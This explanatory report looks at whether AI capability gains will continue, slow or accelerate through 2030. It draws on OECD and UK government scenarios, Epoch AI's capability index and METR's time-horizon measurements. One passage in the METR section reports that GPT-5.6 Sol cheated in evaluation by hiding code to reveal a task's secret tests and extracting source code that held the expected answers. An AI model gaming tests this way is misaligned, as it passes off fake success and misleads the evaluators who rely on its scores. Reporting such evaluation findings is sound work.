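# Will AI capability gains continue, slow or accelerate through 2030?

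## The question and how the possible paths are defined

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines a foundation model as a machine-learning model that developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT and the coding assistants that followed it run on such models, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Their abilities have grown fast. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that on a set of PhD-level science questions the best systems did little better than chance in 2023 but outscored human experts by 2025.

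Forecasters disagree about whether AI capability gains will continue at about the current pace through 2030, slow or stop, or accelerate. Governments have started to plan for several of these outcomes at once, so they have had to describe what each would look like.

### How developers build and improve a model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in enormous quantities of text (the data now also includes images, audio and video). After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. After enough repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and common patterns of argument, because they all help predict the next word.

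A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For frontier models it has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, according to Hobbs and colleagues, while the amount of training data has grown 2.6-fold a year. Developers paid for that growth because of "scaling laws", which describe how prediction error fell by predictable amounts, over many orders of magnitude, as models got larger and used more data and compute. These patterns in past results are not guaranteed to continue, and even if they do, lower prediction error may not keep leading to more useful work.

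A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing a text but rather poor at doing what someone asks. Later training changes that. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. In earlier versions, human raters scored answers for helpfulness. Since OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, developers have put increasing effort into problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and code, and they reward sound intermediate steps as well as correct results. This training produces "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It works best where answers are easy to check, and Hobbs and colleagues report that its gains appear to carry over to other kinds of task less well than gains from pretraining do.

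Running a finished model also takes computing power, known as inference compute. A long chain of reasoning uses far more of it than a short reply, and so does an "agent", a system that plans and carries out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they have more inference compute, so the same trained model can do badly or well depending on how much compute the user is willing to use on a question.

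Developers also improve their methods, which raises algorithmic efficiency, meaning that they need less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. The gains come from better model designs (such as the 2017 transformer, which underlies today's language models), better training recipes and better-chosen data. Hobbs and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of next-word prediction halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it would grow more than elevenfold a year if both trends held. But the two may not be independent. Some analysts find that the most important innovations help large models a great deal and small ones hardly at all, in which case a developer whose compute stopped growing would soon find fewer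 improvements. Others think that limits on compute would do little to slow the improvement of methods.

### Level, rate and acceleration

People who say AI progress is slowing may have any of three quantities in mind. The level of capability is what systems can do at a given date. The rate of gain is how quickly that level rises. Acceleration, which can be negative, is a change in the rate.

One common measure of AI capability is the length of task that a system completes half of the time, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. For software work, Hobbs and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months. If every later doubling also takes seven months, the rate (in doublings per year) is constant, and task length doubles nine times in 63 months, a factor of 512. If each doubling instead takes 30% longer than the one before (7 months, then 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20), task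 length doubles only five times in about the same period. That is a severe slowdown, but systems would still handle tasks 32 times as long as at the start.

In the opposite case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same period then holds almost 22 doublings, a factor of nearly four million, and the curve reaches infinity after 70 months (7 divided by 0.1). This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues, who use exactly these percentages, call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and stop their calculation at tasks of one month, because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. The capabilities of their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2030 if it came 10% faster, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. So two forecasters who agree on the present level and rate can still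 end up about four years apart if one assumes 10% and the other 3%.

### The OECD's four scenarios

The working paper, published in February 2026, uses evidence up to October 2025 and does not state an official OECD position. It defines four broad classes of scenario without assigning them probabilities.

| Scenario | Doubling time of task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 (half succeed) | What systems can do in 2030 |
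|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Growth ends after one more doubling | 4 hours | Short, clearly scoped tasks, with detailed prompting and review by people |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Well-scoped tasks of hours to days; useful assistants that need guidance and checks on important decisions |
| Progress continues | Stays at about seven months | 24 days | Many month-long professional projects in digital settings, under high-level direction |
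| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | More than a month | Almost all professional digital work, with continual learning and broad goals that the systems can revise |

The days in the table appear to be full 24-hour days of work, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, the full length of a calendar month. Two days would then mean 48 hours of skilled work, which is more than a normal working week, and 24 days would mean over three months of full-time work.

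Besides task length, the paper scores each scenario on nine OECD indicators of capability, from language and problem solving to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator, and those scores don't change if progress stalls. In the "slows" scenario, language reaches 4 and no other indicator exceeds 3. In "continues", most indicators reach 4, while social interaction, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence are at 3. In "accelerates", physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4 and all the others reach 5. The main scenarios keep the present unevenness between skills, so the paper adds variants in which it changes. One is a "forgetful" AI, with strong reasoning and creativity but no good substitute for learning on the job.

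For each path, they also looked for a technology that had already followed it. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, because drag and the sound barrier made higher speeds impractical. Antibiotic discovery slowed once the easy ones had been found. Computer chips improved by doubling steadily for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially as new techniques replaced old ones. These examples show that any of the four paths can follow a period of rapid progress, but not which example AI resembles.

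Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The performance they expected for 2030 fell in the "slows" and "continues" range, but all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, some including a halt and some including systems well beyond human ability. The experts ruled out none of the paths because the evidence on each driver of progress was mixed. Reasoning training might never spread far beyond mathematics and code, which favours a stall, but even disappointing returns from larger models would probably add something, and five years without any useful new method would break with the past record. AI tools might speed up AI research, or shortages of energy and of computing power for experiments might cancel out the benefit.

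This finding is weaker than it may sound. A scenario stays on such a list unless someone can refute it, and nine people who reported low confidence in their predictions were unlikely to refute much. The paths can also follow one another. For example, the paper mentions rapid progress through 2027 followed by a plateau.

### The British and international versions

The Government Office for Science published its five scenarios in June 2026 as a tool for testing policy, and likewise gives no likelihoods. The scenarios are built from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of labour and international cooperation. Between them, the scenarios use three trajectories for capability.

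"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" follow a slowed trajectory, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Progress slows only after 2028, in "Slow Burn" because of limited compute, data and model designs, and in "Open Frontier" because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" follow a continued trajectory, in which AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that could take an experienced worker a month or longer. The two scenarios differ in how society uses the same technology, including whether jobs mostly survive. In "Take-Off", automated AI research leads to rapid improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

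The British descriptions match the OECD's upper three classes well: tasks that take days, tasks that take a month, then no practical limit. The British set has no counterpart to a stall, so "slow" there does not mean a plateau. Even its lowest capability score describes systems "substantially more capable than those available today", partly because companies can find better ways to use existing models.

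The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) has the broadest institutional backing. The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to the report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". The report uses the OECD's four classes to describe that range in more detail.

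These three documents share contributors, so they should not be counted as independent judgments. The OECD team worked with the safety report team. Bengio chairs the safety report and was one of the nine OECD interviewees. Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, is listed among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British scenarios. The documents' agreement shows that a group of well-informed people shares a framework, but it adds little to the evidence that every path in the framework is possible.

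### What systems have already reached

By February 2026, when the OECD paper came out, the research organisation METR had measured a frontier model at about 12 hours on software tasks. The Government Office for Science cites this figure but warns that it covers one kind of work at partial reliability. Twelve hours is three times the task length that the OECD's "stalls" scenario gives for mid-2030, and a quarter of the way to the length for "slows". AI capability in software can therefore no longer plateau at its 2025 level. It could still stall in 2027 at a higher level, which would leave the world with much stronger systems than the "stalls" scenario describes.

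The British trajectory in which progress slows has also partly come true. It includes systems that outperform experts in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity and that carry out long digital tasks with little help. The Government Office for Science wrote in June that the systems of 2026 "already operate with high autonomy" and surpass experts in certain domains. Other parts look further off. Models at the time had no natural way to keep learning from experience after release. They could hold new material in a temporary working memory or consult stored notes, or their developer could retrain them. Steady learning on the job is part of the OECD's "accelerates" scenario and of "Take-Off", and it may be a better sign of which path the world is on than another coding record.

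### Why the question is open

The growth in inputs behind recent progress cannot last indefinitely. Five more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply the compute of the largest training runs by about a thousand. The power these runs draw has risen 2.3-fold a year, and an estimate cited by Hobbs and colleagues suggests that a run in 2030 might need 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all US data centres together used. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold a year, which can continue only until it takes up the whole training budget. If capability depends on these inputs alone, gains must eventually slow, and the dispute is about when. But AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose algorithms, automatic tests select the best, and the models then refine those. The system has improved on the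 best known versions of several algorithms used in AI systems. If such contributions grow large enough, each generation of models would shorten the work on the next, and capability could keep improving at the same pace or faster even as the supply of chips, power and money grew more slowly.

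## How the pace of progress is measured

To tell a slowdown from a steady pace, analysts have to place models from different years on one scale. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, provide such a scale only for a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and a better model could not score noticeably higher.

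Most claims about the pace of AI therefore rest on measures designed to stay useful for longer than any single test. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. The best known is METR's time horizon, the task-length measure used in the OECD's scenarios.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI explains the index by analogy with chess, where players have ratings and puzzles can have them too. A player's rating then predicts how likely they are to solve a given puzzle, even one they have never seen. In the index, each model has a single number for its ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A benchmark also has a slope, α, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. An S-shaped logistic curve links the three:

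expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks share a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 to 59% for one at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72% over the same range. Those ten points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Each point on the index therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount on any one test, but the steps from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160 may not be equally useful to a user.

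Epoch AI uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate a range of plausible values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, all at once. A model's ECI is the mean of the range for its ability. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link those tests. It uses no information about release dates or compute, so nothing in the calculation forces newer models to score higher. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

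On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 by definition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored 167 in September 2026. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes a later edition in which it scores 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Scores move by about a point as new results come in, which matters when the leaders are two points apart. By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places.

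Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's estimate is 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These estimates use different start dates and slightly different data, and the gaps between them are too small to show that the frontier sped up again in 2026. They are consistent with one clear acceleration in 2024 and a fairly steady pace since. A single company can still depart from the common trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up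 its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index.

A single overall score can hide differences between a model's abilities. When Epoch AI scores mathematics and software engineering separately, GPT-6 Astra reaches a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Faster progress in mathematics alone would raise the overall index somewhat, but a software company could infer little from that rise. A top score also does not mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

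### METR's time horizon

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

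For each model METR fits a logistic curve like Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

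On the task suite of August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those two points determine the curve relating task length to the chance of success. They are about two and a half doublings apart, so each doubling of task length divided GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 36% chance on a task of four and a half hours, and extending it to 99% reliability gives a task of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because estimating one would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could make the result badly wrong. Success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results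 on the rest.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, such as freelancers, who need longer than people who already know the code. METR expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives METR's results as of April 2026 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 managed 4 minutes, o1 reached 40 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours on a newer suite. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The technology writer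 Ramez Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, while other reports put it nearer 3.

How fast the horizon grows depends on where the fit begins. These are the doubling times that METR (2026) published in January with Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
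| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter windows contain fewer models, and in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. Most later accounts put the doubling time at about four months, still much shorter than the seven months in METR's original work.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 show which parts of this series are reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how the results change when the human times are treated as uncertain, since each task had few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.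 An error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a problem that affects the slope of the trend. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, and all of the gain from o1 to Opus 4.6 was above it. If Fithian is right,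 a chart of doublings overstates progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress, and therefore understates how much progress has accelerated.

Critics mostly dispute the length of the measured time horizons rather than their growth rate. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability at all, and that METR's existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% or 95%. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR concedes much of the complaint about contrived tasks, acknowledging that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A similar gap appears inside companies. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded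 at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, far fewer than a 16-hour horizon would suggest. A constant gap between tests and real work would not affect the measured pace of progress, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean the tests overstate that pace.

### How the strongest models outgrew METR's tasks

A logistic fit needs failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly every task, the data show that its horizon is long but hardly limit how long. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end was below the existing trend and the upper end was far above it, so although the result caused much talk of acceleration in early 2026, it was also compatible with no acceleration.

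In Time Horizon 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human completion times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to estimate. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same standard agent software. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as failures, counted them as successes or left them out.

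In September, METR (2026) instead tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate hard tasks. One was a budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested how well the model judges conceptual arguments. Such tasks give evidence about a particular model but do not extend a series that began in 2019.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities still improve exponentially. Models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,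 for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The update counts against a general halt in 2026. It also makes a single line on a chart a poorer summary than before, because results now depend on how easily a program can check the work.

### What a saturated test can show

Like a sensor with a limited range, a test detects differences in ability only near its own difficulty (*A benchmark is a sensor*). Its designers can include questions from a wide range of difficulties, but then there are few questions at any one level, so the scores are noisier.

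The ECI formula can be used to calculate the loss. With the ARC-AGI values given earlier, a model at 166 should score 98.7%, and OpenAI's own table gives GPT-6 Astra 98.5%. If the frontier gains 15 points over the next year, which is the recent pace, the expected score rises to 99.9%. At half that pace it rises to 99.7%, and at double the pace to almost 100%. On a hundred puzzles, the three cases differ by less than one correct answer. On an imaginary test with the same slope but a difficulty of 170, the same model would score 30%. A year later the score would be 68% at half the recent pace, 91% at the recent pace and over 99% at double the pace, so the three cases would be easy to tell apart.

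By the same formula, scores on a test as steep as ARC-AGI rise from 10% to 90% as models improve by about 21 index points. At 15 points a year, such a test is informative for about 17 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would be informative for only about eight months, so tests would stop being useful soonest when forecasters most needed them.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 could therefore not show whether the next model was slightly or vastly better at mathematics.

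Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in early September. The odds of success rose at a nearly steady rate, roughly threefold per month in both periods, although the gain in percentage points looks like a sharp acceleration, from 30 points in four months to 33 in six weeks. Three scores from different companies' models cannot establish a trend, but they show that a raw percentage rises faster in the middle of its range and flattens at the top, regardless of how ability is changing. Scores also depend on the software used with the model. On the same September day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory.

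### Carrying the trends to 2030

Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months.

The table below starts from 167 points in September 2026 and covers four and a third years. It assumes a starting horizon of 8 hours at 80% reliability, a round number close to the just under 9 hours that Naam's comparison implies for the best models. No one measured that figure directly. A working year is 2,000 hours.

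| Pace from September 2026 | ECI at the end of 2030 | Doublings of the horizon | 80% horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (7.5 points a year) | about 200 | 6.5 | 720 hours, or four months of full-time work |
| Recent (15 points a year) | about 232 | 13 | 65,000 hours, or 33 working years |
| Double (30 points a year) | about 297 | 26 | 540 million hours, or 270,000 working years |

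Even the slow row describes a large change, since a system that reliably completes four-month projects would be far beyond anything METR has measured. Yet it amounts to little more than a return to the pace before April 2024. The OECD's "continues" scenario, with its doubling every seven months, works out at 8.6 points a year, much nearer to the slow row than to the middle one. That path is steady progress against a 2019 to 2025 baseline, but a slowdown of over 40% against the past two years. A good part of the disagreement about whether AI progress will "continue" comes from this choice of baseline.

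The lower rows are not predictions of what AI systems will do. No one can time a person on a task of 33 working years, let alone 270,000. Long human projects also don't fit METR's definition of a task, a self-contained piece of work with a clear measure of success, because they involve other people and their goals change along the way. The rule of five points per doubling comes from models that METR could still measure, on tasks of hours at most, and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the relationship between human time and difficulty can vary even within that range.

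Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so the index could not score a model at 232 unless someone wrote harder tests. Those tests would need to be about 65 points beyond today's frontier, and tests whose scores rise as steeply as ARC-AGI's would have to be replaced about three times to get there.

The projections diverge well before that, though. By September 2027 the frontier would be at about 175 at half the recent pace, 182 at the recent pace and 197 at double. Those gaps are several times larger than the one-point revision to GPT-6 Astra's score, so a year of results on hard enough tests should distinguish a halving of the pace from a doubling.

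## The case that gains continue at about the recent pace

The case for a steady pace rests on the inputs to AI, such as compute, money and research effort. These have grown at fairly regular rates for years, and if they keep growing until 2030, capability should keep rising with them. The fullest version of this case is *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025. Epoch AI treats a long-running trend as the default forecast and then looks for anything that could break it.

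### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the largest run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that many operations. A cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, although any one model's share would be in the billions, because the chips also do other work. The run would draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI thinks developers can manage this, but it sees three credible reasons the trend could change: a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a new way of producing AI, such as automating much of the research.

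To project AI abilities, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the best score on a benchmark at each date. The fit does not include compute, so each projected date assumes that compute, money and research effort keep growing as they did while the scores were rising. The method also works only for benchmarks on which models have begun to improve, so it cannot project when models will gain skills they all still lack.

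| Field | Ability projected for 2030 | Benchmark and projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fix bugs, add features and write difficult scientific programs from a plain-language description | SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports) solved in 2026; RE-Bench (research engineering tasks of about eight hours) in 2027 |
| Mathematics | Turn a mathematician's sketch into a formal proof | FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 |
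| Molecular biology | Answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures; predict how molecules bind to proteins | PoseBusters (binding) within a few years; ProtocolQA (procedures) by 2030 |
| Weather | Better-calibrated forecasts, especially of rare events such as hurricanes | No date; AI could already beat the best traditional models by 10 to 30% on key variables |

Epoch AI regards these abilities as a minimum and expects AI assistants to make desk-based research at least 10 to 20% more productive. The effects outside the office would come later. A shorter companion piece, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, predicts that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

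AI has advanced faster in mathematics than Epoch AI projected. It saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier before the earliest date Epoch AI had given for the benchmark. Epoch AI had also been unsure when AI would prove substantial results on its own, though it thought this plausible before 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

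The software projection is harder to score. The best models solved about 70% of SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but Epoch AI's benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions, so a model could score below 100% without lacking any skill. METR's time horizons of 12 hours and more make the 2027 date for RE-Bench look realistic, but they are not RE-Bench scores. Most of the biology dates are further ahead. So far the evidence counts against a slowdown in mathematics since 2025 but settles little about the other fields.

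### Todd's four drivers

Benjamin Todd bases a similar forecast on the methods that developers use. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published his article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, in March 2025, and he updated it in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Todd attributes recent gains to four drivers and estimates how much further each can go.

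Pretraining is the oldest source of gains. On Todd's figures, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a model trained in about 2028 could have 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same as GPT-4's lead over GPT-2. Todd reports in the 2026 update that larger pretraining runs still bring gains, citing Claude Mythos, which scored well above trend, probably because its run was much larger. But pretraining compute has grown more slowly than before, because developers found more productive uses for their chips.

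Reinforcement learning was the most productive method. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of training its reasoning model R1, and richer developers could afford a thousand times as much. The method also generates its own data. A model attempts 100,000 problems, and developers train the next model on the correct solutions. Gains came faster than Todd expected, and by September 2026 AI had solved six of the 50 unsolved research problems in a newer Epoch AI collection. But reinforcement learning now uses most of the training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024, so the compute devoted to it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

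The third driver is inference compute. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour. In 2026, when OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, its models had written over 100 billion tokens (word fragments), equivalent to roughly a thousand years of human thought. Developers can also train a new model to give immediately the answers an older one reached slowly. The new model can then reach better answers by thinking for longer.

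The fourth driver is agent scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal on long tasks. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. In 2025 Todd wrote that agents worked "a bit", but by early 2026 many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful.

He expects all four drivers to last until at least 2028. But he doubts that compute and the research workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, because chip factories, electricity and the supply of talented researchers all become limits around that time. By then, either AI will contribute enough to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman describe two similar possibilities around 2030 in a podcast Epoch AI recorded in 2025. All three therefore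 forecast a few more years of rapid gains, not a trend that continues indefinitely.

### Why the total can be steadier than its parts

In 2024 many commentators thought progress was stalling because larger pretraining runs seemed to bring less improvement, but reasoning models took off that same year. Todd sees a pattern in which a new driver of progress takes over whenever an old one seems about to run out, keeping the trend lines "weirdly steady". He attributes this to researchers noticing when returns are falling and moving their compute and effort to something better. New drivers have arrived every year or two, and he expects at least one more by 2030. Researchers are already working on the obvious gaps, such as models' inability to learn from a few examples or to keep learning after release.

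Suppose, for example, that every new method adds 10 points to a capability index in its first year, 5 in its second, 2.5 in its third, and so on. Each method's yearly contribution shrinks quickly, but if a new method arrives every year, the total yearly gain settles at 20 points. If one arrives only every second year, the average falls to 10. The long-run pace depends on how often new methods appear and how much each one adds.

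Developers also have a financial reason to divide their spending between training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times more compute for training can reduce the inference compute needed for the same level of ability roughly tenfold. A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could therefore get the same results with 10 units on each, for about a fifth of the total cost. Developers can save money by rebalancing well before either kind of spending stops improving results. Epoch AI also observes that training compute kept growing at its usual rate after the transformer appeared in 2017, and so doubts that an invention in the next five years would disrupt that growth.

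The record is short, however, and only roughly steady. The pace of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and it could fall again if the main source of gains changes. Some of the recent pace may also come from a one-time shift of training compute into reinforcement learning. If the next source of gains is only as good as those before reasoning models, the index could return to rising about 8 points a year, even if researchers find that source in time to replace the current one.

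### If the inputs grow more slowly

Each of these changes happened while developers were adding both compute and researchers. Reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and large teams of agents all use a lot of compute. The record shows that progress can outlast a particular method when total resources are growing fast. It includes no period of slow resource growth, so it can't show what would happen in one. Todd likewise expects new drivers of progress only as long as compute and research talent keep rising.

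Figures in Epoch AI's report suggest that this condition could soon fail. In 2025 a frontier training run used about 2.5% of all leading AI chips in operation, and the total computing power of those chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continues and the largest run grows a thousandfold by 2030 without lasting longer than today's, it will need about 39% of the leading chips then in operation. At the same rates, the largest run in 2032 would need more of these chips than would be in operation.

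Growth in training compute may already be slowing. Edelman said in the Epoch AI podcast that much of the fivefold annual increase had come from longer training runs. Developers have little reason to extend a run beyond three to six months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Without further lengthening, she expected growth of 2.5- to 3-fold a year. She still thought the largest run would reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030. But that thousandfold increase would take more than six years at threefold growth, so both expectations can be right only if the faster growth lasts a little longer or developers use a larger part of their clusters for each run.

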